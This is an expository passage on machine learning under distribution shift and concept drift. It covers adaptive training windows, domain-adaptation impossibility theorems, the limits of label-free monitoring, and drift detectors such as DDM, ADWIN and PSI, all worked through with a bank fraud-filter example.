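The formula for the best window contains D, which is rarely known. A learner usually can't measure D either, because it gets only one example from the distribution at each moment. Mazzetto and Upfal found a way to choose a good window without estimating D.

1. Start with r = 1, the latest example.
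2. Compare each function's error rate on the last r examples with its error rate on the last 2r, and find the largest difference.
3. If this difference is at most four times the limit on the statistical error for r examples, double r and return to step 2.
4. If it is larger, or the archive has run out, stop and train on the last r examples.

For classification, the learner can do step 2 without checking every function separately. It reverses the labels of the newer r examples, leaves the older r as they are, and trains on all of them together. A function that does well on this mixture is right about the old examples and wrong about the new ones, so its error rate has changed the most.

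Steps 3 and 4 work because doubling the window always cuts the limit on the statistical error by about 29 percent. If the two estimates differ by no more than chance could explain, the older half can't add enough drift error to cancel this gain. If they differ by more than that, the distribution must have changed substantially somewhere in the last 2r examples.

Suppose that the fraud rate among foreign payments fell abruptly from 60 to 10 percent 300 foreign payments ago. The rate is about 10 percent in both the last 128 and the last 256, but about 31 percent in the last 512, because 212 of those date from before the change. Chance would explain a difference of only a few points, so a simplified version of the procedure stops at 256. It leaves out 44 usable payments, which makes its estimate only slightly less precise. The published version would need a larger difference before stopping,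 because its margin has to cover every function in the family at once.

Mazzetto and Upfal prove that the resulting error is within a constant factor of what the best window would guarantee, though their proof multiplies the statistical error by 21. If there has been no drift, the window grows to cover at least half of the data, and possibly nearly all of it, and the learner does almost as well as if it had known that nothing had changed.

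Their procedure removes the need to know the drift rate, but the trade-off remains. In the same paper they prove that for any algorithm, including one that adapts to the data, some sequence of distributions within the allowed drift causes an excess error of order

min over r of [√(v/r) + Δ_r],

with a probability of at least 1 in 8. Here Δ_r is the furthest that the distribution has been from its present state during the last r examples.

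Hanneke and colleagues had already solved the problem for noise-free labels, where a simpler test works. Their learner extends the window as long as some function in the family makes few mistakes on the data in it. This test fails with noisy labels because the best function makes many mistakes even when nothing has changed.

Mazzetto and Upfal's procedure has practical limits too. Finding the function with the fewest mistakes is computationally hard for many families, and an approximation that can be off by a factor of α weakens the guarantee by a factor of up to about α². The learner must also be given in advance the rate at which its statistical error falls. Mazzetto gives the example of estimating which items an online retailer's customers are buying. The 2023 procedure needs a fixed list of products, but the retailer keeps adding new ones. The procedure also uses the worst-case statistical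 error, even if nearly all sales come from a few items. His later algorithm estimates the statistical error from the data, so it can handle a changing list and use a shorter window when sales are concentrated in a few items.

### The same limit on repeated decisions

A company that sets a price every day faces a related problem when the relation between price and cost changes. In *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013) measure performance by regret, which is the total cost over T periods minus the total cost to someone who knew each period's cost function in advance. They limit the total change in the cost function over all periods to a "variation budget", V.

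In one of their settings, the cost functions are convex (bowl-shaped) and after each decision the company gets a noisy indication of which direction would have been cheaper. If the costs never change, the best achievable regret grows as √T. If they do change, it grows as V^(1/3) · T^(2/3). Dividing by T gives a regret per period of

(V/T)^(1/3),

which is the cube root of the average change per period, just as the excess error was proportional to the cube root of D. Over a million periods with V = 100, the average change is 0.0001. With constants set to 1, the regret per period is then about 0.046, compared with 0.001 if nothing changes.

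Besbes and colleagues find a smaller penalty when the cost functions curve sharply around their minimum. Regret then grows as √(VT) instead of log T. Some methods can bring the regret per period down to zero if V grows more slowly than T, meaning that change becomes rarer or smaller on average, but no method can if V grows in proportion to T.

Their method requires knowing V. *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (2022) notes that a wrong value can make regret grow in proportion to T. It offers a method that doesn't need V for the harder case in which the company observes only the cost of its own decision. As with Mazzetto and Upfal, the improvement is that the method doesn't need to know the rate of change.

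Some learning methods have guarantees that seem to avoid these limits because they compare the learner with the best single decision in hindsight, which can be a very weak standard. If the right answer is "yes" in half of the periods and "no" in the other half, the best fixed answer is wrong half the time, so a learner that is also wrong half the time has no regret by this measure.

### Learners that write rules

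The trade-off applies to readable rules as well as to sets of weights. *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data* (Schlimmer and Granger, 1986) describes STAGGER, which represents a concept as a collection of weighted logical descriptions. One process adjusts the weights as examples arrive, and another creates new descriptions. STAGGER has no window, but it faces the same trade-off in how strongly the weights respond to new examples. Noise will disturb a weight that a few surprising examples can change substantially, while a weight that reflects long experience will respond slowly to drift.

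The choice is explicit in FLORA, a family of programs that Widmer and Kubat developed in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*. FLORA keeps a window of recent examples and sorts its descriptions into three sets: those that match only positive examples in the window, those that match only negative ones, and those that match both. The first set is its current definition of the concept. When an example enters or leaves the window, descriptions can move between sets.

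The earlier spam rule, "link to an unfamiliar site and sender not in the address book", belongs to the current definition as long as every message in the window that matches it is spam. Once a payslip from the outside firm arrives, the rule matches a legitimate message too and moves to the mixed set. If the company stops using the firm, the rule returns to the current definition when the last payslip has left the window, which happens sooner with a short window. But if the window is shorter than a month, the rule also returns between paydays, and the program blocks the next payslip.

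FLORA2 adjusts the size of its window by rules of thumb. It drops the oldest 20 percent of the window when it detects either of two signs that can signal drift: accuracy that is low and falling, or a sudden need for many detailed descriptions to cover few examples. Three such cuts in a row remove about half the window. Without these signs, the window stays the same size if the concept seems stable and grows otherwise. The user has to set the thresholds for accuracy and coverage, and so partly decides how quickly the program forgets.

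Widmer and Kubat allow a concept to change by any amount but assume that it stays stable for a while between changes. Some assumption of this kind is necessary. They mention an extreme case in which the concept switches at random between "everything is positive" and "nothing is positive" after every example. If both are equally likely, any learner will be wrong half the time, whatever language it uses for its rules.

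### Continual learning

Window methods discard old examples. Researchers in continual learning instead try to teach a model, usually a neural network, new material without erasing what it has already learned. If a network could retain everything and still adapt immediately, the trade-off between old and current data would apparently disappear.

Cossu and colleagues describe the obstacle as the stability-plasticity dilemma, in which making a network quicker to learn new data also makes it quicker to forget old data. For example, if a network is trained on the handwritten digits 0 and 1, then only on 2 and 3, and so on, without any method to prevent forgetting, it loses almost all its accuracy on the earlier digits. Long training can also cause loss of plasticity, in which a network learns new material more slowly than a fresh one would. Restarting the network from scratch restores its learning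 speed but discards what it had learned.

In their 2026 experiments, Cossu and colleagues compared two kinds of change, each with five stages. For covariate shift, the task was always to say whether a digit was odd or even, but each stage introduced two new digits. For concept drift, all ten digits appeared in every stage and the question changed, for example from "is it even?" to "is it greater than 4?". They tested four methods. The first was a network with no protection against forgetting. The second added replay, which mixes stored examples into each training batch, and the third added AGEM, which adjusts any update that would increase the error on stored examples. The fourth was an adaptive random forest, which is designed to follow the current data.

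After each stage, they tested every method on that stage and all earlier ones, using a score on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The table gives the average score and the average change on earlier stages since the method first learned them, over ten runs.

| Method | Covariate shift: average score | Covariate shift: change | Concept drift: average score | Concept drift: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
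| Unprotected network | 0.46 | −0.77 | 0.24 | −1.00 |
| Replay | 0.94 | −0.04 | 0.27 | −0.85 |
| AGEM | 0.89 | −0.13 | 0.24 | −0.99 |
| Adaptive random forest | 0.40 | −0.83 | 0.24 | −1.06 |

Under covariate shift, replay almost eliminated forgetting but performed slightly worse on the newest digits. Under concept drift, no method had an average score above 0.27. That figure is better than it looks, because 10 of the 15 scores in the average came from tests on earlier stages, whose questions no longer applied. A learner that answered every current question perfectly and performed at chance on the old ones would score 0.33.

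Performance on the current question is more informative. The network had great difficulty learning it with replay, because the stored examples had the old labels. An image of a 2 might be labelled "yes" in an earlier stage and "no" in the current one. AGEM did about as well as no protection, and the random forest adapted best.

Like a longer window, replay adds old examples to the training data, which helps while their labels are still correct and does harm once they are wrong. Even under covariate shift, when the old labels are still correct, the model must be flexible enough to fit old and new inputs together. The straight line for braking distances was not flexible enough. If the engineer fits it to equal numbers of low-speed and motorway tests instead of motorway tests alone, its typical error at motorway speeds rises from 1.1 to 4.5 metres.

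The experimental conditions were also fairly easy. Cossu and colleagues gave the continual-learning methods the starting point of each stage, and they compressed the images with a program that had already processed all ten digits. A deployed system would have to detect changes on its own, and its inputs could be entirely new.

Keeping old knowledge has a clearer advantage when earlier concepts return. FLORA3 stores previous concept descriptions and, when it detects a possible change, tests whether one of them fits the recent examples. Some continual-learning methods give each concept its own part of the network so that learning a new one doesn't overwrite the others. Cossu and colleagues propose pairing a fast learner, which follows the current data, with a slow one that retains general knowledge. Their experiments did not test recurring concepts. In one of the most common test designs for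 continual learning, a class never returns after its stage ends.

Choosing between stored rules takes far fewer examples than learning a new one. Suppose the fraud rate on a bank's foreign payments was 60 percent in one period and 10 percent in another. The bank has stored a rule for each pattern and knows that one of the two has returned. It checks ten recent foreign payments and assumes the higher rate if at least four are fraudulent. It will be wrong about 5 percent of the time if the true rate is 60 percent, and about 1 percent of the time if it is 10 percent. The bank still needs labels for those ten payments, and the stored rules don't help if the thieves have switched to a kind of fraud that neither rule covers.

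## What cannot be learned without new labels

To choose between its two stored rules, the bank needed labels for ten recent foreign payments. Labels can take months to arrive. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, puts the delay at 30 to 180 days for card fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer loans. Until the new payments are labeled, the bank has labels only for older payments. Researchers in domain adaptation study this situation and call the old distribution the source and the new one the target.

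### Twelve payments and two worlds

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the difficulty with six source points on a line, all labelled 0, which alternate with six target points, all labelled 1. Suppose the points are payment amounts, where 0 means fraudulent and 1 means legitimate. The old payments, of €2, €4, €6, €8, €10 and €12, were all fraudulent. The new ones, of €1, €3, €5, €7, €9 and €11, are all legitimate. The bank can only use rules that pass payments below some limit and flag the rest.

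This is covariate shift, because the label for each amount is unchanged. The old and new input distributions are also close, since the shares of old and new payments in any range of amounts differ by at most one sixth.

A limit of €2 or less fits the old payments perfectly. But a limit of €2 wrongly flags five of the six new payments, and a limit of €1 flags all six. Any limit that fits the old payments is therefore wrong on at least five of the six new ones.

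In another hypothetical case, the old payments are the same and the new payments have the same amounts, but all the new ones are fraudulent. The table shows the number of mistakes for several limits.

| Limit | Mistakes on old payments | On new payments, if legitimate | On new payments, if fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| €2 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| €6 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| €12 | 5 | 0 | 6 |

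The last two columns always add up to six, because every decision about a new payment is right in one world and wrong in the other. This is true of any rule, not only of limits. The bank's data are identical in both worlds, so a learning algorithm cannot use them to tell the worlds apart. An error rate below one half in one world means an error rate above one half in the other.

The problem gets worse with more payments of this kind. With n old and n new payments alternating, the largest difference in shares shrinks to 1/n, while a limit that fits the source is wrong on at least 1 − 1/n of the target. For a thousand of each, the difference is 0.1 percent and the error is at least 99.9 percent. The paper gives both quantities only up to a constant factor.

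Ben-David and colleagues argue that the example is less contrived than it looks. Although no amount occurs in both sets, giving every missing amount a tiny probability would change almost nothing. They also point out that in realistic tasks with a huge number of possible inputs, the same input, such as an identical photograph, is unlikely to appear in both samples. If none does, any pattern of labels is compatible with covariate shift.

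### What the theorems rule out

Ben-David and colleagues examine three assumptions that are meant to make learning possible:

1. The source and target inputs are similarly distributed.
2. Some rule in the learner's family has a low error on both source and target.
3. P(Y|X) is the same for both, which is covariate shift.

Earlier work had shown that assumptions 1 and 2 are enough together. For any rule h in the family,

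target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + λ + d.

Here λ is the lowest sum of source and target error for any rule in the family. The distance d is twice the largest difference between the shares of source and target data that fall in a region where two rules can disagree. If the six new payments are legitimate, λ is 5/6 and d is 1/3, so the formula gives no useful limit on target error. If they are fraudulent, λ is 0, and a rule that fits the source is wrong on at most a third of the target.

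The bank can estimate d from unlabelled payments, but λ depends on the labels it doesn't have. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) lists about two dozen guarantees of this general type, and most include a term that the learner cannot estimate.

The two impossibility theorems show that if either assumption 1 or assumption 2 is dropped, adding covariate shift, a central assumption in much of this field, does not make up for the missing assumption in the worst case. For any learner and any sample sizes, there is a task that satisfies the remaining assumptions and on which the learner has at least a 50 percent chance of an error rate of one half or more. One theorem covers families such as limits and linear classifiers, and the other covers any family with a finite VC dimension if the number of possible inputs is infinite.

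Unlabelled target data can still be useful. According to *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012), the number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related. But in some settings, most of those examples can be unlabelled target inputs, and the learner needs no more source labels than usual. Unlabelled data help in those settings because an assumption already connects the old labels to the new inputs.

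Making the two sets of inputs look alike does not create that connection. In one popular method, a network transforms the source and target inputs until another network can't tell them apart. For the twelve payments, adding €1 to every new amount would make the two sets indistinguishable. The bank would then flag all six new payments, even if they were all legitimate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that alignment cannot make the target error small if no single classifier works well on both distributions.

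### When reweighting old data backfires

Another common approach, reweighting, gives old examples more influence if they resemble the new inputs. Ben-David and colleagues present two cases in which a learner receives the same data, but reweighting corrects the learner's predictions in one case and ruins them in the other.

Suppose the old payments were spread evenly from €0 to €100, and those between €70 and €90 were fraudulent while all others were legitimate. The best limit on the old data is €70, which is wrong only for the 10 percent of payments above €90. All the new payments fall between €90 and €100.

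If payments of this size are still legitimate, the €70 limit misclassifies every new payment. Reweighting emphasizes the old payments above €90, so the bank raises the limit to €100 and the error falls from 100 percent to zero. But if thieves have moved to larger amounts and the new payments are all fraudulent, the original limit classifies them all correctly, and reweighting raises the error from zero to 100 percent.

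The second case is concept drift, which a method designed for covariate shift isn't meant to handle. But if old and new amounts alternate above €90, as in the twelve-payment example, both cases satisfy covariate shift, and the bank still can't tell which one it faces.

### Concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged

For the same reason, a monitor that uses only inputs cannot detect concept drift that leaves P(X) unchanged. In the card example, the drift cut the fraud rate among foreign payments from 60 to 10 percent, while foreign payments remained 10 percent of all payments. Let T be any quantity that a monitor computes from the inputs, such as the average payment size or the filter's average confidence. If P(X) is unchanged, the distribution of T is too, however much P(Y|X) has changed. This also holds for sequences of payments if their joint distribution, including their order, is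 unchanged.

A good prior estimate of the risk does not help a bank detect a change in thieves' habits that leaves the mix of payments the same. If the bank thinks there is a 5 percent chance of such a change, it should still think so after seeing a million unlabelled payments, because those payments are equally likely whether or not the change has happened.

Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, gives a bound that also covers cases where the inputs do change a little. Suppose that a monitor must decide between two equally likely conditions using only scores computed from the inputs. Its accuracy is at most

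½ · (1 + δ),

where δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two conditions give to any event involving the inputs. If δ is 0, the monitor can only guess. If δ is 0.1, it can be right at most 55 percent of the time. In practice, δ refers to the whole batch of inputs that the monitor examines, so a small change in each input can add up over a large batch.

To test the bound, Sanderink kept 10,000 test images fixed and scrambled their labels in 95 ways. Eight methods that estimate a classifier's accuracy without labels, including a comparison of two models' answers, all scored exactly 0.500 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same methods scored at least 0.98 with blurred or otherwise corrupted images.

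In a similar test on 1.37 million loans, Solozobov left the borrowers' data unchanged and reversed the recorded outcome for 3 percent of loans in 2009, rising to 25 percent from 2013. None of his four label-free monitors changed at all. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reports the same result for payment fraud. Altering labels reduced the recorded fraud rate from 3.6 to 0.2 percent, and the monitors detected nothing in any of the five periods.

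Both Sanderink and Solozobov acknowledge that these outcomes follow from the design, because the monitors never receive the altered labels. The tests confirm that the software works as the theory requires, but they do not measure how often real concept drift leaves the inputs unchanged.

In Sanderink's financial data, a model ranked up to 100 American shares connected with AI, and its rankings deteriorated 39 times in a simulation on historical data. In 23 of these cases (59 percent), neither the inputs nor the model's scores had drifted more than usual over the preceding 20 trading days. The model's average uncertainty across shares distinguished its bad days from its good ones with a score of only about 0.55. These figures come from a single set of shares, and "more than usual" is a loose standard, so the 59 percent is not a general estimate.

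*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a classifier whose precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 in a simulation. Monitors of its 22 inputs gave no reliable warning. Some raised occasional alarms, but they had also done so before the drift.

A monitor that needs labels raises alarms late when the labels arrive late. Oda (2026) measured this in *What Changed?* for a monitor that compares both the inputs and their labels with an earlier period. It detected concept drift after 1,300 examples when labels arrived immediately, after 2,300 when they were 1,000 examples late, and after 3,300 when they were 2,000 late. The delays did not affect its detection of covariate shift, because that needs no labels.

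Monitors can also miss large changes in the inputs if they reduce each input to a single score. In *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) selected images of handwritten letters so that their scores had the same distribution as those of handwritten digits. A monitor that tracked the scores could not detect that letters had replaced the digits. His earlier *Conformal Blindness* (2026) does the same with artificial data. Unlike pure concept drift, this kind of change can be detected with a better score, because the difference is visible in the images.

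### Choosing a repair from inputs alone

Test-time adaptation adjusts a system to unlabelled inputs while it is in use. In *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, Jhawar and Wang (2026) construct two worlds with identical inputs. Adjusting the model lowers its error from 56 to 25 percent in one world and raises it from 21 to 53 percent in the other. If both worlds are equally likely, any method that uses only the inputs to decide whether to adjust will be wrong half the time.

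Their other example is closer to an ordinary engineering decision. In it, a machine gives good parts readings of around −2 and faulty parts readings of around +2, each with a standard deviation of 1. Good and faulty parts are equally common, and the factory rejects parts with readings above 0. Then the average reading across all parts rises from 0 to 1.

One possible cause is that the sensor now reads 1 too high. Moving the cutoff to 1 would then reduce the error from 8.0 to 2.3 percent. Another is label shift, in which faulty parts may have become more common and now make up 75 percent of the total. The best cutoff would then be slightly below 0, and moving it to 1 would raise the error from 2.3 to 11.9 percent.

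One cannot tell these cases apart from the average reading, but could from a histogram, because its two peaks would move in the first case and change height in the second. Jhawar and Wang therefore recommend checking whether the evidence is sufficient before building a better selection method. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) finds that existing theory offers guarantees for test-time adaptation only in particular settings.

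### How this differs from the no-free-lunch theorem

These results are easy to confuse with David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem. The theorem states that every learning method has the same average error on inputs outside the training data, when the average is taken over all possible ways of labelling the inputs, each weighted equally.

Six new payments can be fraudulent or legitimate in 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Whatever the bank predicts, it gets all six right in one combination, all six wrong in another, and three wrong on average across all 64. Even careful analysis therefore does no better than flipping a coin, on average across all 64 combinations.

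Wolpert's theorem averages uniformly over all possible worlds, and the usual objection is that the real world is not a random draw from them. Almost all of those worlds have no pattern, so nothing can be learned in them from experience. For example, 20 payments of different sizes can be labelled in 1,048,576 ways, but a single limit can produce only 21 of these. People and machines do learn from experience, so the objection is a good reason not to conclude from the theorem that all methods are equally good in practice.

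This objection does not apply to the two-worlds argument, because that argument does not average over anything. It requires only two worlds that fit everything the learner knows, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to give a reason for ruling one of them out.

Simplicity is sometimes a reason to prefer one explanation over another. In the twelve-payment example, it is simpler to suppose that all the payments are fraudulent than that odd amounts are legitimate and even ones are not. But simplicity doesn't help with the card filter, where the fraud rate among foreign payments may be 60 percent or 10 percent and neither is simpler. The bank could assume that nothing has changed, which may be right most of the time, but is always wrong when there has been concept drift.

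### What buys a guarantee

Each known guarantee depends on information that the unlabelled inputs do not contain. If the bank knows which kind of shift occurred, it can calculate the filter's new error rate without new labels. Under covariate shift, it weights the old error rates for foreign and domestic payments by their new shares. Under label shift, the filter still flags about 77 percent of frauds and 4.3 percent of legitimate payments, so the bank can work out the new fraud rate from the share of payments flagged. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves a version of this result for label shift that differs between groups of people.

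The next table applies both calculations to the three changes in the card example.

| What really changed | True error | Estimate assuming covariate shift | Estimate assuming label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 17.2% | 17.2% | 13.5% |
| Label shift | 4.5% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Concept drift | 16.2% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

Each estimate is exact when its assumption is true. After concept drift, both methods still give the original 5.8 percent, although the filter's error rate has nearly tripled. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), which covers estimating a model's error under covariate shift, notes that the assumption of covariate shift cannot be tested directly with observable data.

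If no type of payment has become more than B times as common as before, covariate shift can raise a fixed rule's error by at most a factor of B. Foreign payments became four times as common, so the card filter's error could rise from 5.8 percent to at most 4 × 5.8 = 23.2 percent. When the new inputs were very rare before, B is very large and the bound is too loose to be useful. Oda's monitor has a separate result, "incomparable", for periods whose inputs barely overlap, because nobody can then tell from the data whether P(Y|X) has changed.

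A stable causal relation can support predictions even when the new inputs do not overlap with the old ones. An engineer who knows that braking distance grows with the square of the speed can find the constant from low-speed tests and then predict braking distance at high speed. However, the engineer must have grounds to believe that the relation still holds. On a wet road, the constant would be different.

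**Bounded drift.** If a rule's error rate changes by at most D per example, then after r examples without labels it is within rD of its last known value. At D = 0.0001, the margin is 10 percentage points after 1,000 examples and 50 points after 5,000, so the guarantee gradually becomes uninformative without new labels.

How many labels the bank needs depends on what it already knows. If it knows that the six new payments are all of the same kind, one label is enough to classify them all. If any of the 64 combinations is possible, each label classifies only one payment.

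In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) calculate how many labels are needed for classifiers that may give several possible answers. A fraud filter that always answers "fraudulent or legitimate" is never wrong, but it is useless. They prove that, without restrictions on the shift, even unlimited unlabelled inputs are not enough to keep the answers both reliable and as short as possible.

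Their remedy uses labelled examples from the target. Their formula requires at least 42 labelled examples of each of two classes to include the correct answer for at least 90 percent of each class, with 95 percent confidence. With fewer than 42 examples of a class, the method has to include that class in every answer. If 1 percent of payments are fraudulent, the bank would have to label about 4,200 random payments to find 42 frauds.

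A few labels can also be of little help. *Rural Readiness* (2026) studies learning when an adversary chooses the target. In the worst case, labelled target examples do not reduce the source data needed until there are enough of them to learn the target task directly.

### Does very broad training solve the problem?

Distribution shift can still affect the largest models, even though developers train them on text, code and images from an enormous range of sources.

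The overlap guarantee supports part of this claim. If a share w of the training data comes from the conditions in which the model is later used, no input can be more than 1/w times as common in use as in training. A model trained only on one country's payments has no guarantee for another's, but if the second country supplies 1 percent of the training data, B is at most 100, which is a weak guarantee but much better than none. Broad data also give a flexible model examples of inputs that would otherwise be rare, such as the Portuguese payments that caused the card filter's errors.

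Broad training seems to work when the correct answers are stable. The language models in *Test of Time* did no worse on problems from newer papers, presumably because the methods for solving them still worked.

Old data cannot supply answers that did not exist when the developers collected it, such as the later company earnings in *FinCutBench*. Adding more of it can strengthen a wrong answer, as with the outdated medical advice.

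A model may also score high on supposedly new data because it saw the data in training. Gemini 3 Pro seems to have memorized some of the Linux patches, and the same could happen with any public robustness test that is older than the model. Such a score would still be good news for users whose inputs resemble the training data, but it would not show how the model handles other inputs. Testing on material from after the training cutoff rules out this explanation.

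Adding sources has a theoretical limit too. *When More Data Doesn't Help* (2026) considers a learner with data from many related tasks. It proves that, in the worst case, no algorithm using only this data can match the learning rate of one that also knows how closely each task is related to the target. This holds even with an arbitrarily large sample from each task. Broad data may still be useful, but having more of it does not replace knowing which parts are relevant.

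A better argument for large models is that their inputs contain so much information that the right answer rarely changes without the inputs changing too. When a tax law changes, people start to mention the new law in their questions. P(X) has then changed along with P(Y|X), so the impossibility result for pure concept drift no longer applies. A model that can detect questions about a new law may still lack the law's contents, and it needs a source for them, such as the text of the law in the prompt or a search tool. Documentation helped the coding models in *LibEvoBench* for the same reason.

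## Monitoring deployed systems for drift

A bank cannot rule out concept drift from unlabelled payments alone, but it can still monitor its filter for warning signs. A drift detector raises an alarm when the data or the errors no longer resemble those of a reference period. Detectors differ mainly in what they measure and in how large a difference triggers the alarm.

### Inputs, outputs and errors

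The bank can monitor the payments, the filter's answers or the filter's mistakes. It can monitor the payments and answers immediately, without labels. For the answers, it can track a single figure, such as the share of payments flagged, which is convenient when the filter has hundreds of inputs. But the answers depend only on the inputs, so they can't reveal concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

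Mistakes are closer to what the bank cares about, but counting them requires labels. In their survey, Khan and Sadaoui call detectors that count mistakes "learner-based" and those that compare data "distribution-based". Learner-based detectors can react to random noise in the errors, while distribution-based detectors can raise alarms about harmless changes.

### Detectors that count errors

The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which João Gama and three coauthors published in 2004, treats the error rate like a measurement on a factory control chart.

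1. After the i-th labelled payment, calculate the share of errors so far, p, and its standard deviation, s = √(p(1 − p)/i).
2. Keep the values of p and s from the moment when their sum was lowest, as p_min and s_min.
3. If p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min, issue a warning and start storing payments.
4. If p + s reaches p_min + 3s_min, raise an alarm and start counting afresh.

Suppose the card filter has made 58 errors on 1,000 labelled payments, and this is its best record so far. Then p_min is 5.8 percent, s_min is 0.74 percentage points, and the alarm level is 5.8 + 3 × 0.74 = 8.0 percent. Now concept drift raises the filter's error rate to 16.2 percent. After r more labelled payments, the expected share of errors is

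p = (58 + 0.162r) / (1,000 + r).

At r = 160, p is 7.2 percent and s is 0.76 points, which add up to 8.0 percent. DDM therefore gives its warning after about 75 labelled payments and raises the alarm after about 160. Chance runs of correct or wrong predictions can move both figures considerably.

A long stable period makes DDM slower to raise an alarm, because new errors have to outweigh more old results. If the bank had started with 100,000 labelled payments at the same error rate, the alarm would have taken about 1,440 more payments. RDDM, a later version that Khan and Sadaoui describe, discards old results for this reason.

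ADWIN (adaptive windowing), published by Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà in 2007, keeps a window of recent results, with 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. It adjusts the window's length automatically.

1. Add the newest result to the window.
2. Split the window into an older and a newer part, at many different points, and compare the two error rates each time.
3. If the rates differ by more than a threshold ε at any split, raise an alarm and drop the older results.
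4. Otherwise keep everything, so that the window grows.

The threshold is

ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / 2m),

where n is the length of the window and δ sets the tolerated risk of a false alarm. The value of m comes from the lengths of the two parts: 1/m = 1/n_old + 1/n_new. (Khan and Sadaoui call m the harmonic mean of the lengths, but the bound requires half of that.) Like Mazzetto and Upfal's procedure, ADWIN uses as much of the past as agrees with the present. It checks only one error rate, though, where their procedure checks every function in the learner's family.

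With δ = 0.05 and the same initial 1,000 payments, this threshold would miss the concept drift for about 1,270 labelled payments. The formula is cautious because it works for any error rate, and rare errors vary much less than it assumes. Software versions usually account for this, which cuts the wait to a few hundred payments at most.

### Detectors that compare inputs

Lenders have long used the population stability index (PSI) to check whether their applicants have changed. The analyst sorts old and new cases into the same categories and adds up, over all categories,

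PSI = Σ (new share − old share) · ln(new share / old share).

By convention, a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 counts as stable and one above about 0.2 as a reason to act. In the covariate-shift example, foreign payments rise from 10 to 40 percent of the total and domestic payments fall from 90 to 60 percent. The PSI is then 0.3 × ln 4 − 0.3 × ln(0.6/0.9) = 0.54, far above 0.2, even though flagging foreign payments is still the best rule. In the concept-drift example, the shares stay the same and the PSI is 0, but the bank would now do better to switch the filter off.

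PSI measures the size of a change but does not account for the number of cases. With ten categories and 100 payments in each period, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18.

A two-sample test instead checks whether chance could explain the difference. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common choice, uses the largest gap between the cumulative shares of old and new data. That gap is 0.3 under the covariate shift. With 100 payments in each period and a 1 percent risk of a false alarm, the formula in Khan and Sadaoui's survey gives a limit of √(−ln 0.01 / 100), or 0.21, so the test raises an alarm. Large samples cause the opposite problem to PSI's. With a million payments in each period, a rise in the foreign share from 10.0 to 10.1 percent would be significant at the usual 5 percent level, although such a small change would rarely matter.

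Tests that handle many inputs together can take a lot of computing time. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) propose a faster method for companies with very large datasets, such as their employer, American Express. They split the training data, a reference set and the new data into batches. They measure each training batch's distance from a reference batch and from a new batch, then test whether the two distances differ on average. For distance measures that compare every record with every other, splitting 5,000 records into 100 batches of 50 reduces the number of comparisons to a hundredth. They tested the method on artificial data.

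The bank can also train a classifier to distinguish new payments from old ones. If the classifier succeeds, something has changed. D3, one such detector, measures the classifier's success by its AUC, the probability that a random new payment gets a higher "newness" score than a random old one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance. In the covariate-shift example, the best possible AUC is 0.65, so whether D3 raises an alarm depends on whether its user set the threshold at 0.6 or 0.7.

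A classifier can detect changes that a check of each input would miss. Suppose that 10 percent of payments are foreign and 10 percent take place at night. At first the two are unrelated, but later every foreign payment takes place at night. Both shares are still 10 percent, so PSI is 0 for each input. A decision tree would find the change, but a linear classifier would not, because it only adds up each input's separate contribution. Khan and Sadaoui warn that D3 detects only linear patterns of drift.

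### Why the error rate can mislead

The next table applies these measures to the three changes in the card example. "Lowest possible error" is the error of the best rule that uses this input, and the last column shows the extra error from keeping the filter.

| | PSI | Best AUC, old against new | Filter's error | Lowest possible error | Price of keeping the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.50 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0 |
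| Covariate shift | 0.54 | 0.65 | 17.2% | 17.2% | 0 |
| Concept drift | 0 | 0.50 | 16.2% | 8.2% | 8.0 points |
| Label shift | 0.04 | 0.52 | 4.5% | 1.0% | 3.5 points |

PSI is misleading in all three cases. It raises an alarm when the rule is fine and raises none in the two cases where the rule is out of date. DDM does better, but its alarm leads to the right decision only under concept drift. It raises an alarm sooner under covariate shift, after about 150 labelled payments, although no better rule exists. Under label shift, DDM raises no alarm because the error rate falls.

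*On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) explains when a rising error rate is a sound reason to retrain. It proves that a new model will do better exactly when the old model's error has risen, provided that the lowest possible error has stayed the same and the learning method finds the best model given enough data. If the lowest possible error changes, as it does every time in the card example, the old model's error can rise when retraining would not help, or fail to rise when it would.

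The bank can work out the lowest possible error because its filter has only one input. With hundreds of inputs, the only practical way to estimate that error may be to train a new model on recent labelled data and compare it with the deployed system, which is much of the work the alarm was supposed to avoid.

Hinder and colleagues also show that covariate shift can make the old best model wrong if the model is linear, as with the straight line for braking distances, but never if it is flexible, such as a decision tree. In experiments with eight types of model and 11 datasets, both covariate shift and concept drift lowered accuracy in almost every case, so a fall in accuracy did not indicate which had occurred.

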